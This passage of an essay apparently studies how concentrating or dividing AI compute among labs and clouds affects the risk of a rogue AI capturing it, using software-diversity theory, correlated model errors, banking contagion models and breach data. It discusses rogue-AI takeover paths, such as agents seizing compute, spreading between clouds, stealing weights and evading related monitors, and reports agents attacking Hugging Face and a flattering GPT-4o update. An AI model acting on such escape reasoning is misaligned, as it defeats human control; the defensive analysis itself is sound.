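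The researchers found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes fails with a computer's limited precision. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others.

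Knight and Leveson cautioned against generalising too far from their experiment, which used one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience. The experiment shows that an N-version system can be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that N-version programming is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

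### Why hard inputs defeat everyone

A theory published a year before the final paper explains why programs written separately fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

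(mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input but never fails on the rest. One program then fails 0.5% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0025% of the time, but they actually do so 0.25% of the time, 100 times as often. Each additional program halves the chance that all fail, whereas with independent failures it would divide the chance by 200. If no program can handle some of the inputs, the chance that all fail can't drop below the frequency of those inputs, which is the equivalent of βp. For compute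 holders, such inputs are the attacks that would work on anyone.

Voting can make failure more likely on hard inputs. If three programs each have an independent 80% chance of failing on an input, a majority of them fails about 90% of the time.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider programs written by different methods. If θ is the difficulty of an input for one method and φ its difficulty for the other, the chance that both fail is

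(mean of θ) × (mean of φ) + covariance of θ and φ.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example, two methods whose hard 1% of inputs didn't overlap would never fail together. If the same inputs were hard for both, two methods would be no better than one method used twice. Deliberate diversity therefore helps to the extent that the methods have different weak points, which requires more than having different authors.

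Testing can also make different versions of a program more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off between this loss of diversity and the greater reliability of each version. Knight and Leveson gave every program a different set of acceptance tests because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. AI developers that all use the same safety tests may tend to fix the faults those tests reveal and keep the ones they miss.

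Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that the two models describe an average pair of programs chosen at random. A particular pair can be much better or worse than the average, and the world's compute depends on a small number of particular companies. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, but no agreement on how much more.

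### One model at several holders

For AI compute, the most worrying common cause of failure is a single AI model, or several closely related ones, running at many holders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments of the large models on which other companies build. The report is about insurance, and this concentration matters to insurers because one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once.

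Copies of a model have the same weights, so a hidden fault in one is present in all of them. Suppose a model tends to seize computing resources in rare circumstances that no tester thought of, and four holders use it to write code and manage their machines. If half of each holder's 2% annual risk comes from that model and the circumstances arise everywhere at once, all four lose their compute together in one year out of a hundred. Dividing the compute among four holders instead of leaving it with one would then only halve the risk of losing all of it.

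Copies don't always behave alike, because they work on different tasks with different information. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the July attack on Hugging Face, and only about 700 took part in the attack. But the fault can matter even if only some copies misbehave, and a rogue AI that knew about it could try to trigger it everywhere.

A fault that users can see is much easier to fix than a hidden one. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, and the model began flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later. Companies exposed to a hidden fault may not know about it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that developers may withhold what they know about a model's risks for commercial reasons.

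If the defenders found the fault, the safe response would be to stop the model everywhere. They would keep their chips but lose the use of a leading model when they needed it most. They could switch to an older model or another developer's, provided it didn't have the same fault.

Trout and colleagues distinguish three ways in which losses can build up across many AI users:

- A single point of failure is something many users depend on, such as one developer's model. Holders can reduce their exposure by using different suppliers.
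- Correlated losses occur when an outside trigger harms separate deployments together. Examples include a trick that defeats the safeguards of every model and an attack that poisons the training data of several developers. Changing supplier doesn't help if all the suppliers have the weakness.
- Systemic losses come from interactions between agents, such as feedback loops like those behind stock market flash crashes. No shared fault is necessary, and the closest equivalent for compute is trouble that passes from one holder to the next.

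Holders also share other points of failure, including TSMC's chip factories and the cloud companies' management software.

An increase in an attacker's abilities can be a common cause of failure even if nobody has introduced a new fault. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A rogue AI with that ability could attack many holders through the software they share. Their risk would rise sharply at the same time, even though the flaws had been there for years.

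Trout and colleagues also give reasons for reassurance. Each big developer offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup from another developer. Developers fix problems quickly, and although researchers have demonstrated attacks on shared weaknesses, none of these attacks has caused a major loss so far. But backups are designed for a model that stops working, and a model with a hidden fault would appear to work normally. Nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depends on the same developers, cloud companies or tools, so there is little data for estimating the common-cause fraction.

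### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using a different model at each holder helps only if the models have different weaknesses. Researchers have measured something related, how often models give the same wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions on another, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

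Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 5 points higher on the first leaderboard and 13 or 14 points higher on the second. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Buying both might have given a holder almost no diversity.

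A hiring simulation by the same researchers shows how this weakens redundancy. They had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description, then simulated up to 20 firms that each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the gap may not be entirely due to error, but adding firms still helped much less than it would have if their choices had been independent.

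AIs that make similar errors are also worse at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was larger when both models came from the same company. If holders use AI to watch their AI agents, a monitor closely related to the agent may miss the behaviour it is meant to catch.

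The pattern appears in newer work too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models had each been right 80% of the time and failed independently, their majority would have been right more than 99% of the time.

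Part of this agreement comes from the questions, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and some answer keys are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong, and traced some of these unanimous errors to flawed questions, which the models may have answered correctly.

None of these studies gives a common-cause fraction for compromises. Exams measure mistakes, and a model may act against its operators without making any. The studies do show that buying models from different companies is a weak guarantee that they will fail independently. Littlewood and Miller's probability model supports choosing a backup whose developer used different data and training methods. Such a backup may be less capable, since the most accurate models made the most similar errors.

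## How trouble spreads from one holder to the next

Holders can fail together from a common outside cause, but one holder's failure can also cause another's. A rogue AI that controls a cloud company's machines may be able to break into the laboratories that rent them. Economists have long studied the same process among banks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites a fitting definition of systemic risk, in which one event starts a series of losses that spreads from institution to institution.

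### Safer banks in a riskier system

*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that spreading money over many investments can lower each bank's chance of failing and still make a crisis of the whole system more likely. If every bank holds the same mix of investments, the banks tend to fail in the same years.

A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose there are two banks and two assets. Each year, each asset independently has an 8% chance of losing 60% of its value and a 2% chance of losing all of it. A bank fails if it loses at least half its money. The banks can buy one asset each or split their money equally between both assets.

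| Chance in a year | One asset each | Both assets each |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| At least one bank fails | 19% | 4.6% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

A bank that holds both assets survives a 60% fall in one of them. It fails only if one asset loses everything or both fall by 60%, so its own risk of failure drops by more than half. But the other bank now holds the same assets and fails at the same time, which makes a joint collapse 4.6 times as likely.

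Which arrangement is better depends on how much worse a joint collapse is than two separate failures. Separate banks are better here if a joint collapse does extra harm equal to more than three single failures. Wagner finds that once a crisis brings such extra costs, full diversification is no longer desirable, and the best amount of it may be arbitrarily low. A bank regulator must therefore trade off making each bank as safe as possible against keeping the banks different from one another.

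The size of the worst losses also matters. If the example's 2% chance of a total loss were instead an extra 2% chance of a 60% fall, the two banks would fail together 1% of the time in either arrangement. Diversification would then make each bank safer without making joint failure more likely. All the harm in the table comes from the rare total losses, which are large enough to make a bank fail even if it has only half its money in the asset.

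*Diversification disasters* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2011) studies this dependence in a more general model. Each bank shares risks because that is best for the bank itself, and ignores the effect on everyone else. This can be bad for society when the risks are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are much more common than a bell curve would predict. In those cases, society would be better off with less sharing and a lower chance of a massive collapse. Even a small share of heavy-tailed risks may be enough to cause harm, since in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk* (Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez, 2013) diversification becomes harmful when only about 2% of the shocks come from a heavy-tailed distribution.

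Data centre outages are common and usually short, and spreading work over several clouds is a good protection against them. The capture of a whole fleet would be rare, but the loss would be enormous. A laboratory that chooses its suppliers with outages in mind could make that loss worse without noticing, because its outage record would only improve.

### Debts that pass losses along

Banks also lend to one another, so one bank's failure can cause another's. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) ask which pattern of lending is safest. In their model, each bank invests in a project and owes money to other banks. It also owes outside debts, such as deposits, wages or taxes, which it must pay first. In a normal year, the project earns enough to cover the outside debts and leave a small surplus. If one bank's project does badly and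 that bank can't pay the others in full, some of them may be unable to pay their own debts.

The model compares networks in which every bank owes and is owed the same total. In the complete network, each bank borrows equally from all the others. In the ring, each bank borrows from only one, so the debts form a single circle. Suppose there are ten banks, each with a cushion of 1, and their debts to one another are large compared with the cushions.

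| Size of the loss | Complete network | Ring | Two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 bank fails | 5 banks fail | 5 banks fail |
| 12 | all 10 fail | all 10 fail | 5 banks fail |

With a loss of 6, the first bank uses up its cushion and leaves 5 unpaid. In the complete network, the nine others divide the 5 among them, lose about 0.56 each and survive. In the ring, the whole 5 falls on one bank, which absorbs 1 and passes on 4. The next passes on 3, and the loss runs out only after five banks have failed. In the separate groups, each bank borrows equally from the other four in its group, so those four each face a loss of 1.25 and the whole group fails.

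A loss of 12 is more than all ten cushions combined, so when the complete network spreads it to every bank, they all fail. Two separate groups do better because the first group has only five cushions, which leaves outside creditors to bear the remaining 7, and the other group loses nothing.

The switch happens when the loss equals the number of banks times the cushion, here 10. Below that point, the complete network is the safest and the ring is the least safe. Above it, both are the least safe, and networks made of weakly linked groups are safer. If several banks take a loss at once, each loss can be smaller, so two simultaneous losses of just over 5 would be enough to pass that point. Contagion is therefore worse when a common cause hits several banks at once.

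The result depends on debtors being able to default. Acemoglu and colleagues note that when gains and losses pass along in proportion, a ring is as stable as any other regular network. Similarly, in the contest formula, dividing compute among holders made no difference when the chance of winning was proportional to compute.

In a version of the model with unequal banks, a general collapse still depends on whether the loss exceeds the combined cushions of all the banks. A bank that makes up a quarter of the system reaches that point when it loses four times its own cushion, while a bank that makes up 1% would have to lose a hundred times its cushion. The biggest banks are therefore the most likely to start a general collapse, even if they are no more likely to have a bad year.

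The number of links a bank has is a poor guide to which bank is the most dangerous. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the distance from one bank to another as the average number of steps it takes to get there by moving from debtor to debtor. Each step goes to a random debtor of the current bank, with bigger debtors more likely. When a bank suffers a large loss, the banks nearest to it by this measure fail, so the bank nearest to all the others does the most damage.

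### Who rents from whom

The most important links between holders of compute are rental contracts. The table shows the main ones as of May 2026, but it isn't complete. Most entries come from Epoch AI, and OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave are also public.

| Owner of the chips | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | rents | rents | rents |
| CoreWeave | rents | rents | rents |
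| Amazon | rents | rents | – |
| Oracle | rents | – | rents |
| Microsoft | rents | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | – | rents | – |

Twelve of the eighteen possible links exist, and at least seven of them date from 2025 or 2026. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic added CoreWeave in April 2026 and then agreed to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Meta began signing large cloud deals in late 2025.

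The main reason was probably the need for compute, not safety. Hourly prices for AI chips rose by about 30% during the first months of 2026, and a laboratory that needs several times as much compute every year has to take it wherever it can. The links are also getting larger. Anthropic and Amazon, for example, agreed to bring another gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips online in 2026. In the banking model, multiplying every debt by the same factor makes any network more fragile.

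The roles of compute owner, renter and AI developer overlap. Google rents chips to three laboratories that compete with its own, and SpaceXAI rents to Anthropic while training rival models. Meta owns more compute than OpenAI rents, but also rents from other companies. All nine companies in the table are connected, with at most four links between any two. Microsoft and SpaceXAI have no contract with each other in the table, but Microsoft is linked to OpenAI, OpenAI to Google, Google to Anthropic, and Anthropic to SpaceXAI.

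A second kind of link goes the other way, with cloud companies running the laboratories' finished models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that this work would add about 25% to OpenAI's compute and a similar proportion to Anthropic's. The laboratories don't control the machines used for it. A cloud company presumably needs a copy of a model's weights to run it, so each new cloud partner gives a rogue AI another place to steal them from.

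A compromise seems to spread more easily from a cloud company to its tenants than the other way. Someone with full control of the cloud's management systems also controls the machines that run tenants' software, while a tenant has to break through the barriers that the company built to keep its customers apart. Modal's barriers held during the July attack on Hugging Face. This is only one case, but it suggests that the chance of a compromise spreading from a tenant to the cloud company is well below 100%.

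No single company can see the whole network. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes the same problem among British financial firms that build their services on a few AI suppliers. These firms share a dependence that none of them can see on its own or remove with its own controls. Similarly, a laboratory knows which clouds it uses, but it may not know which of its suppliers' other customers have weak security.

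### Three clouds and three laboratories

Suppose three cloud companies each own a third of the world's compute, and three laboratories each use a third. In the paired arrangement, each laboratory rents all its compute from a different company, which makes three links between laboratories and companies. In the shared arrangement, each laboratory rents a third of its compute from each company, which makes nine links.

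If each cloud independently has a 2% chance a year of a long outage, a laboratory paired with one cloud has a 2% chance a year of losing all its compute. A laboratory that shares three clouds loses a third of its compute about three times as often, but it loses everything only if all three are down, which has a 1 in 125,000 chance. Based on outages alone, any laboratory would prefer to share.

Suppose a rogue AI with no compute of its own compromises one cloud. It can use any chip whose owner or tenant it controls. Each link between two companies also gives it a 10% chance of spreading from one to the other, in either direction.

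In the paired arrangement, the rogue AI gets exactly a third of the world's compute. Even if the compromise passes to the cloud's tenant, it gains nothing more, because the tenant uses only chips that the rogue AI already has. In the shared arrangement, the tenant also has chips in the other two clouds. If c clouds and l laboratories fall, the defenders keep

(1 − c/3) × (1 − l/3)

of the compute. One cloud and one laboratory together cost them five ninths, which leaves the rogue AI ahead by 5 to 4.

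| Share of the world's compute captured | Paired | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 100% | 72.9% |
| Five ninths | 0 | 19.7% |
| Seven ninths | 0 | 5.3% |
| Eight ninths | 0 | 1.5% |
| Everything | 0 | 0.6% |

The average loss rises only from 33% to 41%, but the chance of losing more than half rises from zero to 27%. If the contest formula holds with m = 2, the defenders' chance of losing the fight after one compromise rises from 20% to 34%.

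The next table shows the chance that the rogue AI ends the year with more than half the world's compute, assuming each of the six companies has an independent 2% chance of being compromised that year.

| Chance of passing along each link | Paired | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46% | 0.57% |
| 1% | 0.46% | 0.89% |
| 10% | 0.46% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 0.46% | 10% |

Sharing is almost harmless if the links are secure. If a compromise has a 10% chance of spreading across each link, sharing makes the loss of most of the world's compute nearly eight times as likely, but raises each laboratory's own chance of compromise only from 2.2% to 2.7%. A laboratory would still choose to share, because sharing nearly eliminates its outage risk. The banking models show the same conflict between private and public safety.

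The example overstates the risk of sharing by assuming that a rogue AI in control of a laboratory can use all the chips the laboratory rents, at every cloud. A laboratory that gave each cloud separate credentials and staff could keep much of the protection against outages while making it harder for a compromise to spread between clouds. The example also understates the risk by treating clouds and laboratories as equal. An intruder who began at Google would start with a bigger share and three direct links to large tenants.

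### Where compute differs from banking

A bank's loss shrinks as it spreads to other banks. In the ring, the unpaid amount fell from 5 to 4 to 3 because each bank absorbed some of it, and dense links helped because they brought in more banks to absorb the loss. A compromise doesn't shrink this way as it spreads. A stolen password works as well on the tenth system as on the first, and a rogue AI can copy a set of weights without losing the original. The banking argument for dense links therefore applies to outages, where another cloud's spare chips can make up for the missing ones, but hardly at all to captures.

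A compromise may even grow stronger as it spreads. Unlike a failed bank's losses, captured compute can be used to attack the next company. A rogue AI with a third of the world's chips could put far more effort into the next break-in than it put into the first. The 10% in the example should then rise with every company it compromises.

The bad years in the banking models also arrive at random, whereas a rogue AI would choose where to start and which links to try. It could also try the same link repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. The worst case is therefore a more natural basis than the average for planning against an intelligent opponent. Acemoglu and colleagues compare networks this way, calling one more resilient than another if its worst outcome, across every choice of the banks that the losses strike,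 is better.

Banks in trouble can often turn to a lender of last resort, usually the central bank, which can create money and lend it to a sound bank before a panic ruins it. Nobody can create chips at short notice. The nearest substitute would be an agreement among owners to lend one another compute in an emergency, which would help the defenders use what they have left. But if the agreement relied on standing connections between their systems, it would add links through which a compromise could spread. Wagner finds that his result extends to banks that insure one another.

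Regulators are starting to treat AI suppliers a little like important banks. Shelby describes how the British Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system. Under rules of this type, regulators assess whether a service would survive a disruption. The rules are less suited to capture by a rogue AI, which would keep the service running if it wanted to stay hidden. Shelby makes a related point about AI systems whose answers slowly get worse while every monitor shows the service as available.

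Holders of compute can cut off a compromised partner, whereas a bank can't cancel its exposure to a failing borrower because it has already lent the money. A laboratory can cancel a cloud's credentials and a cloud can disconnect a tenant, perhaps within minutes, and nothing more can then spread through that link. But this works only if the compromise hasn't already crossed it. The July agents spread through Hugging Face within hours, while OpenAI took days to notice, so a partner that relied on OpenAI to warn it would have heard too late.

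## Whether more holders means more break-ins

Most of the examples assume that every holder has the same 2% annual risk of compromise, whatever its size, so the expected loss is the same whether the compute is concentrated or divided. If small holders are easier to break into, dividing the compute raises the expected loss. If large holders are more tempting targets or make worse mistakes, dividing it lowers the expected loss as well as the tail risk.

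### The case for a few large holders

Much of the cost of security doesn't depend on the number of chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closing the security gaps at AI developers would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, and that private companies may lack the resources or information to do it alone.

Suppose good protection costs $200 million a year, an invented figure, whatever the holder's size. At the rental prices used earlier, a tenth of the world's compute costs $44 billion to $70 billion a year, so security would add less than 0.5% to the bill. It would add 3 to 5% for a holder with 1% of the compute and 29 to 45% for one with 0.1%, and a holder that small would be tempted to go without good protection. The fixed cost of security is therefore a strong argument against dividing compute among a thousand holders, but a weak one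 against dividing it among ten.

Some people also want to keep AI compute in a few known places because inspectors could then check all of it. If they suspected a rogue AI was at large, they could visit every site with a paper list, plug a monitor and keyboard into the machines to see what was running, and cut the power if necessary. This is mainly an argument for fewer sites rather than fewer holders, since one company can own dozens of sites and ten companies can rent space in the same one.

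The simplest argument is that each new holder gives an attacker another target, so break-ins happen more often.

### The case against

A holder's value to a rogue AI can grow faster than its size. Suppose a rogue AI with 0.1% of the world's compute can try to capture a holder with 25% or one with 2.5%. If it succeeded, the defenders would have 3 times its compute in the first case and 37 times in the second. In the contest formula with m = 2, the rogue AI's chance of winning would be 10% after capturing the large holder and 0.07% after capturing the small one, a difference of about 140 times. It would do better to attack the large holder even if its chance of breaking in were a hundred times lower than for the small one.

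The risk may also grow with a company's size if the rogue AI starts inside it. A laboratory with ten times as much compute can run ten times as many agents, any of which could go wrong. If the risk were exactly proportional to compute, dividing one holder into ten would give each a 0.2% risk instead of 2%. Break-ins would be as frequent overall as before, and each would involve a tenth as much compute.

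A sole holder also has no rivals with both the expertise and the incentive to expose its mistakes. Outsiders can already help expose problems. Hugging Face made the July attack public four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

### Weakest links and high walls

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer, whose later work on contests appeared above, analysed three ways in which separate people's efforts can combine to produce something they all share. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to the reliability of computer systems and illustrated them with a city's defences:

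- Total effort: the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of the builders' work.
- Weakest link: the wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as the lowest point.
- Best shot: the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Each person in Varian's model weighs the cost of effort against the benefit of a working system. When reliability depends on total effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else relies on it. When reliability depends on the weakest link, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful person, so everyone matches the effort of the person with the lowest ratio. Adding people with different costs therefore makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

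To see the size of the effect, suppose the probability of failure falls exponentially with effort (as e⁻ˣ). Each person then wants to stop when that probability equals the cost of a unit of effort divided by the value of a working system. If this ratio is spread evenly between 1% and 5% across people, the average probability of failure is as follows.

| People | Weakest link | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
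| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 1.4% |

In the weakest-link case, the number of people matters only if some are more careless than others. The careless ones cause the damage, and a larger group is more likely to include some. AI developers already differ in this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting their models' weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitments on security.

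Keeping a rogue AI from getting any foothold is a weakest-link problem, because the AI needs only one holder of compute with poor security. The same is true of protecting model weights, since a copy stolen from the most careless laboratory is as useful as a copy of the same model stolen from the most careful one.

Outmatching a rogue AI that already has a foothold is closer to total effort, because the defenders' compute adds up. If they lose a holder with 1% of the world's compute, they lose only that 1%, however badly the holder guarded it. A third part of the defence, finding ways to fix flaws or better detect rogue agents, resembles best shot, since one laboratory can find a solution and the rest can copy it.

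When security depends on total effort, adding holders may not reduce the probability of failure. If one holder working alone would accept a 2% probability of failure, ten identical holders in the exponential example also end up at 2%, because each counts only its own benefit. Counting the benefit to all ten would justify reducing it to 0.2%. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) finds that adding backups can even make a system less reliable when people rely on one another to do the work.

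When security depends on total effort, Varian recommends that the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost pay for the harm to everyone else. When it depends on the weakest link, every party has to take care, and a party that expects full compensation has no reason to. Varian recommends a negligence rule for that case, under which a party pays only if it fell short of a set standard. For compute, that would mean a minimum level of security for every holder, including the small ones.

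Varian also considers an attacker who chooses how hard to try. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away, but if the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort. Doubling a holder's size might double its value to both sides, which would leave the comparison unchanged. But the example above suggests that its value to a rogue AI can more than double, while the company counts only its own losses and not the danger to everyone else.

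### One project or several

The fullest debate about these arguments concerns AGI projects, meaning efforts to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, examines how merging the Western projects or closing all but the leader would affect racing between companies and countries, the concentration of power, and security.

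The essay gives two reasons to expect a single project to be more secure. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it would have more money and probably access to the government's best protection. But it might also provoke more serious attacks, and provoke them earlier, before its defences were ready.

The size of a single merged project could also be a weakness, because some openings for an attacker depend on the number of people and buildings rather than the number of projects. In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a co-author gives the example of three laboratories with 100 employees each. A government that wanted to beat China might replace them with one project of 1,000 people, which would have more staff to bribe or deceive than the three laboratories combined.

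The authors conclude that the effect on weight theft is unclear. They lean against a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power, and they list security among the ways they could be wrong. They expect the US government could protect several projects if it chose to. In the comments, one author estimates that it could protect two to five projects at the second-highest, or perhaps the highest, level of a five-level security scale.

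Several readers thought the essay underrated the danger of having more AGI projects. One compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AIs. If a single dangerous AI could cause a catastrophe that safe ones couldn't prevent, the world should build as few AGIs as possible. The same reader expected a government project to care about security at least as much as the average company, and pointed out that thieves can choose a company that is below average. This is the weakest-link argument, with the risk coming from differences in security between companies.

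In the reader's numerical example, a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If there were three projects and the thief had to divide its effort, its chance might be 33% for each, or 70% for at least one success.

With the same numbers, dispersal is safer if the thief wants compute. A single project would lose all its compute half the time. Three equal projects would lose at least two thirds of the compute about 26% of the time and all of it about 4% of the time, and the expected loss would fall from 50% to 33%. Dispersal helps here because each theft captures only the victim's chips, whereas a thief who wants weights needs to succeed only once.

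The author who replied thought one good project might matter more than one bad one, because a single responsible laboratory could find a reliable way to align AI systems and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods lead to dangerous behaviour. He expected the good project to matter more for the next few years, though this could reverse once AI can design weapons of mass destruction. The reader doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

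In 2025 the same author wrote that other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six.

Later work has mostly considered how to run a single project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the US government should create one, but cites a RAND report which found that stopping determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. Its proposals, meant to replace some of the scrutiny that rivals would provide, include a board with legal authority to refuse the training of new models, an internal audit team, and a channel through which technical staff can dissent anonymously. These checks are all internal to the project, and Hadshar and Davidson had already asked what would stop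 a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project run jointly by several governments. Commenters on the earlier essay disagreed about whether such a project would be more secure. One thought the states best able to steal the weights would be members and so would have no need to steal them. Another expected those states to pass what they learned to secret projects at home.

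### What breach records show

Records of ordinary cyberattacks suggest that large companies are successfully attacked more often than small ones. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), sponsored by the US government's cybersecurity agency, uses more than 150,000 publicly known incidents to estimate each size group's annual chance of at least one incident, relative to the median organisation.

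| Annual revenue | Relative chance of an incident |
|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.60 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.67 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.20 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49 |
| Over $100 billion | 3.46 |

The bottom rows matter most, since renting even 1% of the world's compute would cost $4 billion to $7 billion a year. Across the bottom four rows, each step down brings roughly ten times the revenue but only 1.4 to 2.1 times the chance of an incident. Ten companies, each a tenth the size of a giant, would therefore have about five to seven times as many incidents in total as the giant, although each would be less likely to have one.

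The harm from more break-ins depends on how much compute the attacker gets from each one. If the attacker gets everything the victim has, dividing the compute among more holders reduces the expected loss. If the attacker gets a fixed number of chips whoever the victim is, the expected loss rises five to seven times, but each loss is small compared with the world's supply.

The true difference between small and large companies may be greater than the table suggests. The study calculated these chances using only organisations in its incident database, which leaves out the many small companies with no known breach. The study also divided each group's incidents by the total number of companies in it, which gave a figure of 0.53 for the smallest companies and 620 for the largest, though this measure also counts repeated incidents at the same company.

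The difference has been shrinking. The chance of an incident at companies with revenue under $100 million has more than doubled since 2008. For companies with more than $100 billion, it has fallen by a third according to one passage of the study and by half according to another. The researchers guess that the reasons might include bigger security budgets at large companies and criminals' growing preference for easy targets.

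DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official British survey, finds a similar pattern. In it, 42% of micro businesses, 46% of small ones, 65% of medium ones and 69% of large ones reported a breach or attack in the previous year. Most of these cases involved phishing (fraudulent messages sent to trick staff), and a typical case cost the victim nothing.

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* cautions that organisations can report only the breaches they have detected. Large companies may detect more of their breaches, since 76% of them have a formal plan for responding to incidents, compared with 21% of micro businesses.

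Better defences could also offset some of the extra attacks on large companies. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, uses scores from a company that rates firms' security. Exposure to attack rises with revenue in every industry, but preparedness is fairly high for very small firms, lowest for those with revenue of $1 million to $10 million, and highest for the largest. The paper, which does not necessarily reflect the office's views, concludes that mid-size firms are rich enough to attract attackers but often lack the resources for strong defences. The scores come from a model, not from observed attacks, and the weakest firms in the data are far too small to hold much AI compute.

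None of this evidence measures the chance that an attacker takes over a company's whole fleet of chips. An incident in these records may be a stolen laptop or a defaced website, and the attackers were people. The records are still a reason to doubt that small holders must be much easier to compromise, but they can't show that small holders would be harder for a rogue AI to compromise.

### How much riskier could small holders be?

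Suppose one holder has all the world's compute and a 2% annual risk of losing it. The alternative is ten equal holders, each with an annual risk of q and a common-cause fraction of 10%.

The ten holders lose at least half of the compute if the common cause strikes, or if at least five of them fall separately. The common cause has a probability of 0.1q. If it doesn't strike, each holder falls on its own with a probability of 0.9q. The chance of losing half or more is

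0.1q + (1 − 0.1q) × P(at least 5 of 10 fall).

If q is 2%, this comes to 0.2%, a tenth of the risk with one holder. The risk reaches 2% when q is about 14.6%, with 1.46 percentage points from the common cause and 0.54 from separate failures. Each small holder could therefore be about seven times as risky as the large one before a loss of that size became more likely than with one holder.

At that point, the expected legitimate share of compute has fallen from 98% to under 86%, and at least one holder is compromised in about three years out of four. The two worlds have the same chance of losing half the compute, but the world with ten holders loses about seven times as much on average.

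The break-even point depends heavily on how large a loss would be disastrous.

| Disastrous loss | Break-even risk for each small holder | Compared with the large holder's 2% |
|---|---|---|
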